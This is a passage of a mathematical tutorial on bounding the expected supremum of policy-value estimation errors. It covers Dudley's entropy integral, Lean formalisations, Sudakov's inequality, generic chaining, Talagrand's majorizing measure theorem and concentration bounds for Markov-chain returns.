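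This count includes patterns that differ in a single patient, which chaining groups together. Vershynin proves that, with distance measured by $\sqrt q$, the covering number is at most $(2/\varepsilon)^{Cv}$ for a constant $C$, whatever the number of patients. The proof takes policies that are all at least $\varepsilon$ apart and draws a small random subset of patients on which they still differ. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then applies to the subset, whose size depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on $n$. Since $\sqrt{\log(2/\varepsilon)}$ has a finite integral, Dudley's bound is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$.

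For threshold rules, counting patterns gives the bound $2\sqrt{2\log(n+1)/n}$. For chaining, $4^k$ evenly spaced thresholds form a net at scale $2^{-k}/\sqrt2$, apart from rounding, and using fixed parents gives the bound $6.3/\sqrt n$. The chaining bound is smaller from about 150 patients on, and at 10,000 patients it is 0.063, compared with 0.086 from counting patterns. If treatment always yields a reward of 1 and no treatment yields 0, the true expected supremum is about $0.63/\sqrt n$. In this case there is indeed no logarithm, and the chaining bound is ten times too large.

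### The conditions, and what computer-checked proofs revealed

Dudley's bound can fail if an uncountable class is too irregular. Suppose a simulator draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each $t$ in this interval there is a policy that wins 1 if $U = t$ and 0 otherwise. Every policy has value 0. Any two policies have the same deviation with probability one, so all distances are zero and the bound is zero. Yet after a single run, the policy with $t = U$ has an estimated value of 1.

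*Separability* excludes such cases. It requires a countable set of policies such that, with probability one, the deviation of every policy in the class is a limit of deviations of policies in that set. The supremum over the class then equals the supremum over the countable set. If deviations vary continuously with the policy, any countable dense subset works. The deviation of a threshold rule can jump as the threshold changes, but rational thresholds are enough, because a small enough increase in the threshold doesn't change the treatment of any sampled patient.

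The class must also be *totally bounded*, meaning that it has a finite net at every scale. In Ng and Jordan's game with infinitely many actions, infinitely many actions differ from each other on half of the simulator's random numbers, so no finite net exists at small scales and the bound is infinite, as it should be. The entropy integral must also be finite for the bound to be useful, but it is already infinite for Lipschitz doses with two measurements.

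Textbooks often leave some of these conditions unstated. Mathematicians have recently written the proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so every condition must be explicit. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy*, proved the symmetrisation bound, McDiarmid's inequality and a version of Dudley's bound for Rademacher complexity that stops at a smallest scale. In this version, the distance between two functions is the root-mean-square difference of their values on the sample. The bound multiplies the entropy integral by $12/\sqrt n$ and adds four times the smallest scale to account for stopping the chain there.

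Much of their work concerned *measurability*. The supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be a random variable, in which case its expectation is undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first proved their generalisation bounds for countable classes and then extended them to separable ones. The extension requires both each observed reward and the true value to vary continuously with the policy. They derived the continuity of the true value from a common bound on all the rewards and a mild topological condition that holds in every metric space. They could not find this set of conditions stated in the standard texts. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for VC classes, at the step that introduces the random signs.

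Chaining bounds $E\sup X_\pi$ rather than $E\sup|X_\pi|$, and the former is the quantity that matters for choosing the largest estimate. For a class with a single policy, $E\sup X_\pi$ is zero but $E\sup|X_\pi|$ is not. Duchi shows that for a symmetric process, $E\sup|X_\pi|$ is at most twice $E\sup X_\pi$ plus the mean absolute deviation of any one policy.

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) proved Dudley's bound for general sub-Gaussian processes as part of a Lean project of about 30,000 lines. They planned the proofs, and an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the details. Their theorem assumes a totally bounded class, a finite entropy integral, deviations that vary continuously with the policy, and finite exponential moments of the differences. It also assumes that one policy has a deviation of exactly zero. This last assumption doesn't limit the result, since we can subtract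 one policy's deviation from all the others without changing the expected supremum.

Some of these hypotheses matter more in Lean than on paper. On paper, an infinite entropy integral makes the bound trivially true. But Zhang and colleagues define the metric entropy as zero where the covering number is infinite, so without total boundedness the theorem would give false finite bounds. Lean also assigns zero to the integral of a function that has no finite integral, so a process with infinite exponential moments would satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition. Their theorem therefore has to assume that the moments are finite.

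Their constant is $12\sqrt2 \approx 17$, although they use fixed parents as Duchi does. Their covering numbers allow nets with members outside the class, but the chain must use members inside it, so they have to count at half the scale. This raises the constant by more than the fixed parents lower it.

The same distinction affects the step from finite subsets to the whole class, which assumes that a subset never needs a larger net than the full set. This is true if the net's members may lie outside the set being covered, but it can fail if they must lie inside. For three policies at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the middle one alone is a net at scale 1, but if we remove it, the remaining two need a net of two. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), which uses chaining to prove that certain random processes have continuous paths, repairs the step by halving the scale for the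 full set, since a subset needs at most as many net members at scale $\varepsilon$ as the full set needs at scale $\varepsilon/2$.

The computer checks proofs, but people still have to check that the statements are true and are the intended ones. Zhang and colleagues found three false statements among their intermediate goals. One required a bound on the ratio $N(\varepsilon)/N(2\varepsilon)$, which does not follow from total boundedness. If $m$ policies are all at distance 1.5 from each other, a net chosen from among them needs $m$ members at scale 1 but only one at scale 2. The AI agent repeatedly failed to prove the false statements and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proofs, until the human authors constructed counterexamples.

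## How tight the bounds are: lower bounds, classes on which Dudley fails, and generic chaining

For the threshold rules and the smooth dosing policies, the entropy integral shrank at the right rate as the number of patients grew, though its constant was at least ten times too large. In other classes, the ratio of the integral to the true expected supremum grows with the size of the class, so no constant factor can correct it. We need lower bounds on the supremum to find such classes, and these bounds require stronger assumptions about the noise than the sub-Gaussian condition. The theory is most complete for normal noise.

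### A reward with uncertain weights

We return to the reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as days of illness, side effects and cost, where the estimated weights have independent normal errors $g = (g_1, \dots, g_m)$. We choose the unit of reward so that each error has standard deviation 1. A policy that produces the average features $t = (t_1, \dots, t_m)$ then has the deviation

$$X_t = \langle g, t \rangle = \sum_{k=1}^m g_k t_k.$$

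Let $T$ be the set of feature vectors that the class can produce. The difference $X_s - X_t = \langle g, s-t \rangle$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\|s-t\|$. So the deviations form a sub-Gaussian process for the Euclidean distance, and the defining inequality holds with equality.

Vershynin calls $E \sup_t \langle g, t\rangle$ the *Gaussian width* of $T$. It is roughly $\sqrt m$ times half the width of $T$ in an average direction. We can also estimate it by drawing random weights $g$ many times, using planning to find the optimal policy for each draw, and averaging the values of these policies under their own weights. The variance of the value from one draw is at most the largest variance of any single deviation, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most 1% of the largest standard deviation.

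The model covers any finite family of jointly normal, mean-zero deviations. *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem* (Zadik, 2026) writes out the standard argument, which factors the covariance matrix as $AA^\top$ and uses the rows of $A$ as feature vectors. By the central limit theorem, the average returns of a fixed finite class become jointly normal as the number of runs grows, so the Gaussian case also describes simulated policies after enough runs.

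### Sudakov's lower bound

Two policies at distance $D$ already force the expected supremum up to $0.40D$, because the larger of their deviations averages half the mean absolute difference. Many policies that are far apart force it higher. *Sudakov's inequality* states that for a Gaussian process and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$E \sup_t X_t \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon \sqrt{\log N(T, d, \varepsilon)},$$

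where $c$ is a universal constant.

The proof replaces the policies with independent ones. A largest $\varepsilon$-packing is also a net, so it has at least $N(T, d, \varepsilon)$ members. Let $Y_t$ be independent normal variables, one for each member $t$, with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. The difference between two of the $Y_t$ has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, and the difference between the corresponding $X_t$ has a larger one. By the *Sudakov–Fernique comparison inequality*, larger standard deviations of the differences make the expected maximum at least as large, so $E \sup X_t \ge E \max Y_t$. For a thousand members, $E \max Y_t$ is $3.24\,\varepsilon/\sqrt2 = 2.29\,\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log 1000} = 2.63\,\varepsilon$. The ratio of the first to the second rises from 0.48 for two members towards 1 as the number of members grows, so $c = 0.47$ works.

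The comparison inequality comes from a gradual change of $Y$ into $X$. Let $Z(u) = \sqrt u\, X + \sqrt{1-u}\, Y$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, with $X$ and $Y$ independent, and replace the maximum with the smooth function $f(x) = \frac1\beta \log \sum_i e^{\beta x_i}$, which approaches the maximum as $\beta$ grows. Integration by parts for normal variables gives

$$\frac{d}{du} E f(Z(u)) = \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_{i \ne j} \big( E(X_i - X_j)^2 - E(Y_i - Y_j)^2 \big)\, E\, p_i p_j,$$

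where $p_i$ is the share of $e^{\beta Z_i(u)}$ in the sum. Every bracket is non-negative, so $E f$ increases on the way from $Y$ to $X$. This calculation depends on the exact form of the normal distribution, and without it the lower bound can fail.

*Lecture 11* (Vershynin, Chen and Jin, 2020) compares Dudley's and Sudakov's inequalities on a plot of $\sqrt{\log N(T, d, \varepsilon)}$ against $\varepsilon$. Up to constants, Dudley's bound is the area under the curve, and Sudakov's is the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it with a corner at the origin. When $T$ is the unit ball, the rectangle has an area of at least $0.43\sqrt m$, the true supremum is close to $\sqrt m$, and Dudley's bound with its constant of 12 is $17\sqrt m$. All three have the same order because a few coarse scales contribute most of the area. If many scales contribute equally, the area under the curve is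 much larger than that of any rectangle under it, and the true supremum can be close to either bound.

### When the scales really add up

Suppose a policy consists of $m$ separate yes-or-no decisions, and decision $k$ sets feature $k$ to either $1/k$ or $-1/k$. The largest deviation belongs to the policy that matches the sign of every $g_k$, so

$$E \sup_t X_t = \sum_{k=1}^m \frac{E|g_k|}{k} = 0.80 \sum_{k=1}^m \frac1k.$$

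This is 6.0 for a thousand decisions and grows like $\log m$, but the area of the largest rectangle never exceeds 1.07. Fixing the first $j$ decisions and setting the other features to zero gives a point within about $1/\sqrt j$ of every policy that makes those $j$ decisions. The $2^j$ such points form a net at that scale, so $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log N}$ is at most about $\sqrt{\log 2} = 0.83$. Sudakov's bound therefore misses nearly all of the supremum in a large class of this kind, because it uses only one scale, while noise at every scale can add to the value of a single policy.

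Dudley's bound has the right order here because the class is symmetric. A Gaussian process is *stationary* if, for any two policies, some transformation of the class takes one to the other and preserves all distances. Here, reversing a fixed subset of the decisions in every policy is such a transformation. Xavier Fernique proved in 1975 that the expected supremum of a stationary process is at least a constant times the entropy integral.

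One can see why by running the chaining argument in reverse. Sudakov's inequality has a stronger form with a remainder. If $P$ is an $\varepsilon$-packing, then

$$E \sup_{t \in T} X_t \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\log |P|} + \min_{s \in P}\, E \sup_{t \in B(s, \alpha\varepsilon)} X_t,$$

where $B(s, \alpha\varepsilon)$ is the set of policies within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of $s$ and $\alpha$ is a small constant. A step of the chaining upper bound has almost the same form, but with the *largest* of these local suprema in place of the smallest. In a stationary process all balls of the same radius have the same expected supremum, so we can repeat both inequalities at finer and finer scales, and they add up the same terms.

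Most policy classes are not symmetric in this way. A rule that treats almost nobody has little noise in its neighbourhood, while a rule that treats half the patients may have a lot. The minimum and the maximum then differ, and the upper bound uses the noisiest neighbourhood at each scale for every policy.

### Classes on which the entropy integral is too large

Now suppose the features share a budget, so that a policy can produce the features $t$ only if

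$$\sum_k \Big(\frac{t_k}{a_k}\Big)^2 \le 1.$$

The set $T$ is then an ellipsoid with semi-axes $a_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest deviation is $\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2 g_k^2}$, whose mean lies between $0.80\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}$ and $\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}$. If there are infinitely many features, with $a_k = 1/(\sqrt k \log k)$ for $k \ge 2$, the squares $1/(k \log^2 k)$ sum to 2.11, so the expected largest deviation is between 1.15 and 1.46.

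The entropy integral is infinite, which we can see by grouping the features into blocks from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}$. In each block the semi-axes are all roughly $2^{-n/2} \cdot 1.44/n$. The policies that use their whole budget on one block form approximately a ball of that radius in $2^n$ dimensions, which has an expected supremum of about $1.44/n$. Up to constants, the entropy integral adds these terms over all blocks, and $\sum 1/n$ diverges. But a policy must divide its budget among the blocks, so the most it can achieve is the square root of the sum of the squares of these terms, which is finite because $\sum 1/n^2$ converges. Adding was correct for the yes-or-no decisions because they had no shared budget. Van Handel's *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* (2015) describes ellipsoids as the classical example of this failure.

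The same thing can happen with independent policies. Suppose the card player tests rule number $k$ on $100(1 + \log k)$ hands, so that the first rule gets 100 hands and the millionth gets 1,482. Later rules have slightly less noisy estimates, and this is enough to keep the expected supremum bounded however many rules there are. In the Gaussian model, the corresponding class consists of the points

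$$t_k = \frac{e_k}{\sqrt{1 + \log k}}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $e_k$ is the vector with 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The union bound gives

$$P\big(\sup_k X_{t_k} \ge u\big) \;\le\; \sum_k e^{-u^2(1+\log k)/2} \;=\; e^{-u^2/2} \sum_k k^{-u^2/2}.$$

For $u \ge 2$ the last sum is at most $\sum 1/k^2 = 1.64$, so the expected supremum is at most 2.1 for every $m$. The argument uses only sub-Gaussian tails, so it also applies to the card player. The card player's expected supremum stays below $2.1 \times 0.05 = 0.105$.

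Dudley's bound grows without limit on these points as $m$ grows. The policies whose deviations have standard deviation at least $\varepsilon$ are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and there are about $e^{1/\varepsilon^2 - 1}$ of them, so $\sqrt{\log N}$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$. Integrating $1/\varepsilon$ from the smallest standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{1+\log m}$, up to 1 gives $\frac12\log(1 + \log m)$. This grows very slowly, from 1.3 for a million policies to 2.7 for $10^{100}$, so in any class that one could list, the constant 12 loosens the bound more than the divergence does.

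Randomised policies give a larger gap. Suppose a policy picks one of $m$ fixed rules at random, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and the rules have independent standard normal deviations $g_k$. The deviation of the mixture is $\sum p_k g_k$. As with the card player's two rules, mixing does not increase the expected supremum, which is still at most $\sqrt{2 \log m}$.

But it adds a lot to the metric entropy. Consider the policies that mix $j$ of the rules with equal probability. Two such policies with few rules in common are a distance of order $1/\sqrt j$ apart. For $j \le \sqrt m$, we can choose a set of these policies that are all that far from each other, and the logarithm of its size is of order $j \log m$. The scale $1/\sqrt j$ therefore contributes about $\sqrt{\log m}$ to the integral. There are of order $\log m$ scales, if each is half the one before, so the integral is of order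 $(\log m)^{3/2}$ and too large by a factor of order $\log m$. Chen and Jin show that the metric entropy is no larger than this by using Sudakov's inequality to bound it from the supremum. Since the supremum is at most $\sqrt{2\log m}$, the metric entropy at scale $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $(\log m)/\varepsilon^2$.

With $m$ features the loss can't be worse than that. Vershynin gives the bound

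$$\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\log N(T, d, \varepsilon)}\, d\varepsilon \;\le\; C \log m \cdot \sup_{\varepsilon>0}\, \varepsilon\sqrt{\log N(T, d, \varepsilon)},$$

so in $m$ dimensions both Dudley's and Sudakov's bounds are within a factor of order $\log m$ of the truth. At each scale, the contribution to the integral is at most the area of the largest rectangle. Scales far below $1/\sqrt m$ times the expected supremum add little, because a set in $m$ dimensions has no further complexity to reveal there. Between that scale and the diameter, one can halve the scale only about $\frac12\log_2 m$ times, plus a constant.

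For mixtures, the remedy is to apply the maximal inequality to the $m$ original rules, since mixing cannot increase the maximum. For the ellipsoid, we used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both remedies rely on the special shape of the class.

### Generic chaining

*Generic chaining* fixes the general argument by adding up the steps for each policy separately before taking the largest total. Dudley's bound takes the longest step at each scale and adds these up, even though they may belong to different policies. In each of the failures above, no policy needs a long step at every scale. In the list of rules, for example, we can reach rule $k$ in one long step from a policy with no noise.

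It is convenient to fix the sizes of the nets instead of their scales. Let $T_0$ contain one policy and let $T_n$ contain at most $2^{2^n}$ for $n \ge 1$, so that the sizes are at most 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. Each limit is the square of the previous one, which makes $\sqrt{\log |T_n|}$ grow geometrically, like $2^{n/2}$. Write $d(t, T_n)$ for the distance from $t$ to the nearest member of $T_n$. In this notation, Dudley's bound is a constant times

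$$\sum_{n \ge 0} 2^{n/2} \sup_{t \in T} d(t, T_n),$$

and the generic chaining bound is a constant times

$$\gamma_2(T, d) = \inf_{(T_n)}\, \sup_{t \in T}\, \sum_{n \ge 0} 2^{n/2}\, d(t, T_n),$$

where the infimum is over all sequences of sets with the allowed sizes. Moving the supremum outside the sum can only make the result smaller.

The proof changes one step of the chaining argument. Previously we bounded the expected maximum over all links at a level, which depends on the longest link. Now we give each link an allowance in proportion to its own length. Let $\pi_n(t)$ be the member of $T_n$ nearest to $t$. A link of length $\ell$ at level $n$ exceeds $u\,2^{n/2}\ell$ with probability at most $e^{-u^2 2^n/2}$, and there are at most $2^{2^{n+1}}$ links at that level. For $u = 3$, the probabilities that any link at any level exceeds its allowance sum to only 0.2%. Otherwise, every policy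 satisfies

$$X_t - X_{t_0} \;\le\; u \sum_{n \ge 1} 2^{n/2}\, d(\pi_n(t), \pi_{n-1}(t)),$$

where $t_0$ is the single member of $T_0$. By the triangle inequality, the sum is at most a constant times $\sum 2^{n/2} d(t, T_n)$. The chance of exceeding the bound falls rapidly as $u$ grows, so the expected supremum is also at most a constant times $\gamma_2$.

We can check this on the points $e_k/\sqrt{1+\log k}$. Add a policy with no features, whose deviation is always zero, and let $T_n$ consist of it and the first $2^{2^n} - 1$ points, with $T_0$ containing only the added policy. Point $k$ is at distance $1/\sqrt{1 + \log k}$ from $T_n$ until $T_n$ includes it, and at distance zero afterwards. The weights $2^{n/2}$ of the levels before then sum to at most $3.42\sqrt{\log_2 k}$, so the total for any point is at most 4.1, however long the list. In Dudley's version, every level adds about 1.2,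 because some point always remains outside $T_n$. For a million points, the generic chaining sum is 3.2 and Dudley's is 5.2. Squaring the number of points adds about 1.2 to Dudley's sum.

### Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem

Generic chaining is an upper bound for every sub-Gaussian process. Michel Talagrand proved that for Gaussian processes it is also a lower bound:

$$c\,\gamma_2(T, d) \;\le\; E \sup_{t} X_t \;\le\; C\,\gamma_2(T, d),$$

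with universal constants $c$ and $C$. For normal noise, then, the distances between policies determine the expected supremum up to a constant factor, and no method can improve on the best chain by more than that.

The quantity $\gamma_2$ is never more than a constant times Dudley's entropy integral and can be far smaller. Talagrand's theorem on $\gamma_2$ dates from 1985, so Banerjee was already wrong to call Dudley's inequality "the sharpest known inequality" in a 2021 report on policy values.

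The name comes from an earlier formulation, which uses a probability measure $\mu$ on the class instead of nets. Zadik states the theorem with the functional

$$\mathcal M(T, d) = \inf_\mu\, \sup_{t \in T} \int_0^{\mathrm{diam}(T)} \sqrt{\log \frac{1}{\mu(B(t, r))}}\; dr.$$

Here $1/\mu(B(t,r))$ replaces the covering number, and it may differ from policy to policy. We want to choose $\mu$ so that no policy has too little mass near it. In a stationary process we can spread the mass evenly. Each ball of radius $r$ then has a mass of roughly one over the covering number, and the bound reduces to Dudley's integral.

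According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), Fernique apparently conjectured as early as 1974 that such measures characterise bounded Gaussian processes. In 1983, Gilles Pisier urged Talagrand to work on the conjecture. Talagrand proved it in 1985 without constructing the measure. An elementary proof followed in 1992, using Sudakov's inequality, concentration of measure and a fairly simple construction.

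One consequence is *Talagrand's comparison inequality*. Suppose the differences in a sub-Gaussian process have variance proxies no larger than the variances of the corresponding differences in a Gaussian process. Then the expected supremum of the sub-Gaussian process is at most a constant times that of the Gaussian process. We can therefore replace unfamiliar sub-Gaussian noise with normal noise and compute the expected supremum for that, by simulation if necessary, without finding any nets. For example, if the errors in the reward weights are independent and sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1, every upper bound on a Gaussian width also holds for these errors, up to a constant factor.

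The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't explain or reduce the tenfold gaps in the earlier examples. It also applies only to the supremum of the noise. A lower bound on that supremum doesn't give a lower bound on regret, because regret is zero if all the policies are equally good.

### A proof by comparing two guesses

The lower bound is the hard half of the theorem, and mathematicians have kept looking for clearer proofs of it. Van Handel's *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) gives a short proof that still relies on Sudakov's inequality for its essential step. Zadik's proof avoids that inequality and turns the task of bounding the supremum into a statistical estimation problem.

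Suppose someone draws a feature vector $x$ from $T$ according to a known distribution, the *prior*, and shows us $y = s x + g$. The larger $s$ is, the clearer the signal. We guess the vector $\hat u_s$ in $T$ that makes $y$ most likely, which is the one that maximises $\langle y, u \rangle - \frac s2\|u\|^2$. Zadik proves that for a finite class

$$E \sup_{t \in T} \langle g, t \rangle = \frac12 \int_0^\infty E\|\hat u_s - x\|^2\, ds.$$

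So the expected supremum is exactly half the total squared error of this guess over all signal strengths, for every prior.

To prove it, define

$$\Phi(s) = \max_{u \in T} \Big\{ \langle g, u - x \rangle - \frac s2 \|u - x\|^2 \Big\}.$$

At $s = 0$, $\Phi$ is the largest deviation minus the deviation of $x$. The deviation of $x$ has mean zero, so $E\Phi(0)$ is the expected supremum. As $s$ grows, $\Phi$ falls to zero, because the best choice is eventually $u = x$. The maximiser at each $s$ is our guess $\hat u_s$, and the slope of $\Phi$ at $s$ is $-\frac12\|\hat u_s - x\|^2$. Integrating the slope over $s$ gives the identity.

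Two policies are enough to check it. Let $T = \{a, -a\}$, so the expected supremum is $a\,E|g| = 0.80a$. The guess has squared error $4a^2$ if the noise reverses the sign of $y$, which happens with probability $P(g > sa)$, and zero otherwise. The expected squared error is therefore $4a^2 P(g > sa)$, and half its integral over $s$ is $2a \times 0.40 = 0.80a$, which matches the expected supremum.

The average of $x$ given $y$ has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate, including this guess, so the expected supremum is at least half the total error of that average. The rest of the proof shows that for the worst prior this total error is at least a constant times $\mathcal M(T, d)$, apart from a term of the order of the diameter, which the two-policy bound covers. The information that $y$ carries about $x$ grows at a rate of $s$ times the smallest mean squared error. If $T$ has many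 well-separated members, telling them apart takes a lot of information, so the error must stay large over a long range of $s$. A minimax argument due to Liu connects the worst prior to the best measure $\mu$.

A class is therefore more prone to large selection errors when its members are harder to recognise through noise. The proof also shows that the extremal distribution is the prior under which they are hardest to recognise.

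### Computing the bound

Using $\gamma_2$ or $\mathcal M$ on a particular class requires finding good nets or a good measure. *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer* (2020) observes that finding the best measure is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. *The Dual Majorizing Measure Theorem for Canonical Processes* (2025) gives a deterministic algorithm that approximates the expected supremum in time polynomial in the size of the class. The algorithm applies to weighted sums of independent variables, which need not be normal.

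If we can list the members of a class, simulation is easier and more accurate, because averaging the largest deviation over random draws of the noise involves no unknown constant. The deterministic algorithms answer the theoretical question of whether randomness is necessary. The generic chaining functional is most useful for proving how the supremum grows across a family of classes.

### Why the lower bounds need more than sub-Gaussian noise

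None of these lower bounds extends to sub-Gaussian processes in general, because the sub-Gaussian condition only bounds from above how much the deviations differ from each other. For example, if every estimate is exact, all the deviations are zero and the condition holds for any distance. We can therefore use a distance derived from Hoeffding's lemma to prove an upper bound on the supremum, but not a lower bound.

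Knowing the exact variance of every difference isn't enough to determine the expected maximum either. Suppose each of a thousand policies gets one run, and each run independently wins or loses 1 with equal probability. The differences between results have the same variances as those between independent standard normals, for which the expected maximum is 3.24, but here the maximum can't exceed 1. After many runs per policy, the averages are close to normal and the Gaussian calculation is accurate again.

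For bounded returns, symmetrisation leads to sums with random signs. One can bound the supremum of $\sum_i s_i t_i$ over vectors $t$, where the $s_i$ are independent fair signs, by generic chaining or by ignoring the signs and adding up the absolute values $|t_i|$. One can also split each vector into two parts and use a different method for each. Talagrand conjectured that the best such split always gives a bound of the right order, and Witold Bednorz and Rafał Latała proved it in 2014. For the thousand policies above, adding absolute values gives a bound of 1.

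Zadik notes that the usual obstacle to going beyond normal noise is the lack of a substitute for Sudakov's inequality, so a proof that doesn't use the inequality is promising. Two other 2026 papers follow this direction. *A remark on the majorizing measures theorem for general processes* extends the lower bound to other kinds of noise under a condition on the KL divergence, and *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* applies the Bayesian approach to random signs. Determining the size of the supremum remains a major open problem for linear rewards whose weight errors depend on each other and have a general log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm).

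## When returns come from sequential decisions: mixing, shared randomness and the horizon

Most of the policies so far made one decision per run, such as choosing a dose. In many problems a run is a sequence of decisions, and each action changes the situation in which the policy chooses the next one. Suppose a policy treats a patient for 100 days and receives a reward of 1 for each good day and 0 for each bad day, so its return is the number of good days. To bound the expected supremum over a finite class, we need the $\sigma$ of this return. For an infinite class, we also need to know how much the returns of similar policies can differ.

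Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma = 50$, because the return lies between 0 and 100. The standard deviation is exactly 50 if the first day decides, with even odds, whether all the days are good or all are bad, because the return is then either 0 or 100. If the days were independent, $\sigma$ would be 5.

Real patients are usually somewhere in between. Suppose the patient's condition carries over to the next day with probability 0.9, and is otherwise redrawn as good or bad with equal probability. This is a *Markov chain*, meaning the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. If the first day is also good or bad with equal probability, the standard deviation of the return is 20.7.

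### How one day affects the rest of the run

Suppose we learn the patient's condition $X_i$ one day at a time and update the expected return after each day. The change on day $i$ is

$$M_i = E[R \mid X_1, \dots, X_i] - E[R \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}].$$

The changes $M_i$ add up to $R - ER$, and each has mean zero given the earlier days, so they are called martingale differences. If $M_i$ lies in an interval of length $b_i$ once we know the earlier days, Hoeffding's lemma gives $E[e^{\lambda M_i} \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}] \le e^{\lambda^2 b_i^2/8}$. Multiplying these bounds together, starting from the last day, shows that $R - ER$ is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\frac14\sum_i b_i^2$, which is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.

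It remains to find $b_i$. Let $c_j$ be the most that the return can change if we alter only the state on day $j$, which is 1 here. A different state on day $i$ changes that day's reward and also the distribution of the later days. To measure the second effect, let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the largest *total variation distance* between the distributions of the run from day $j$ onwards, given two different states on day $i$ and the same past. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.) Set $\Gamma_{ii} = 1$, and $\Gamma_{ij} = 0$ for $j < i$. Then $b_i \le \sum_j \Gamma_{ij} c_j$, and the variance proxy is

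$$\frac{\|\Gamma c\|^2}{4}.$$

*Concentration of Measure without Independence* (Kontorovich and Raginsky, 2016) derives this bound from a more general theorem, and Banerjee follows its proof. When the steps are independent, $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix and the bound becomes McDiarmid's inequality in the exponential form given in *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* (2026).

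For a Markov chain, let $\theta$ be the largest total variation distance between the distributions of tomorrow's state, given two different states today. In the example $\theta = 0.9$, because a good day follows a good day with probability 0.95 and a bad day with probability 0.05. Each step shrinks the difference between two distributions by at least the factor $\theta$, so $\Gamma_{ij} \le \theta^{j-i}$. The rows and columns of $\Gamma$ then sum to at most $1/(1-\theta)$, so its norm is at most that too. With $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1,

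$$\sigma \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt H}{2(1-\theta)}.$$

For the patient this is 50, no better than the range alone. Using the actual row sums, which are smaller near the end of the run because fewer days remain, gives $\sigma = 46$. The day-by-day argument clearly improves on the range only if $H$ is well above $1/(1-\theta)^2$, which is 100 here.

### Sharper variance proxies

The chain's true standard deviation is less than half of 46, so most of the loss comes from the argument. On a typical day the patient's condition can move the expected return by about 10, and Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance possible with that range, which is 25. But the condition changes on a given day with probability only 0.05, and a change of 10 with that probability has variance 4.75.

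We can reduce the loss by learning the states in blocks of $s$ days. The rewards inside a block can vary by at most $s$, and its last day affects the expected later rewards by at most $\theta + \theta^2 + \dots = \theta/(1-\theta)$, which is 9 here. The variance proxy is therefore at most

$$\frac{H}{4s}\Big(s + \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\Big)^2.$$

With ten-day blocks, $\sigma$ falls to 28 after allowing for the end of the run. The best block length is about $\theta/(1-\theta)$, which gives $\sigma^2 \approx H\theta/(1-\theta)$. Mixing, the fading of a chain's dependence on its past, then begins to help at about 36 days instead of 100. Kontorovich and Raginsky state a general theorem for blocks that extends one by Daniel Paulin. Banerjee uses blocks as long as the *mixing time* $\tau$, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters, and gets a variance proxy of order $H\tau$.

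A different method gives almost the exact value. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, consider a *stationary* chain, one whose state has the same distribution on every day. Let $\lambda$ be the largest correlation between any function of today's state and any function of tomorrow's. They prove that the total reward is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy

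$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda} \cdot \frac H4.$$

In the example, $\lambda = 0.9$ and the first factor is 19, so 100 dependent days are worth about five independent ones. Fan and colleagues show that this factor can't be smaller in general, using chains that, like our patient, either keep their state or start afresh.

| $\sigma$ of the number of good days | 100 days | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| From the range of the return | 50 | 5,000 |
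| Martingale argument, day by day | 46 | 500 |
| Martingale argument, blocks of ten days | 28 | 300 |
| From the correlation $\lambda$ | 22 | 218 |
| True standard deviation | 21 | 218 |
| If the days were independent | 5 | 50 |

*Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (2026) gives a tail bound that depends on the chain only through its mixing time, which is useful when $\lambda$ is unknown. The number of steps divided by the mixing time replaces the sample size.

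For a finite class, we can use these values of $\sigma$ directly in the maximal inequality. Suppose we try a thousand treatment policies on 100 simulated patients each, and every policy produces a chain with $\lambda \le 0.9$. The expected supremum is then at most 8.1 good days, compared with 18.6 if we use only the range. The condition has to hold for every policy in the class. Under a policy that makes a robot stand still, the robot stays where it started, so $\theta = 1$ and mixing gives no improvement.

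The starting state also matters. If every patient starts on a bad day, the expected number of good days is 45 instead of the stationary 50. Fan and colleagues extend their bound to such starts, but it still bounds deviations from the stationary mean and gains an extra factor of 2 here. When we average $n$ runs, the factor becomes $2^n$, and the bound does not shrink to zero as $n$ grows. The martingale argument avoids this because it bounds deviations from the true mean for any start. *Statistical inference for Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2025) uses a similar inequality for any starting distribution, with a variance factor proportional to the square of the mixing time.

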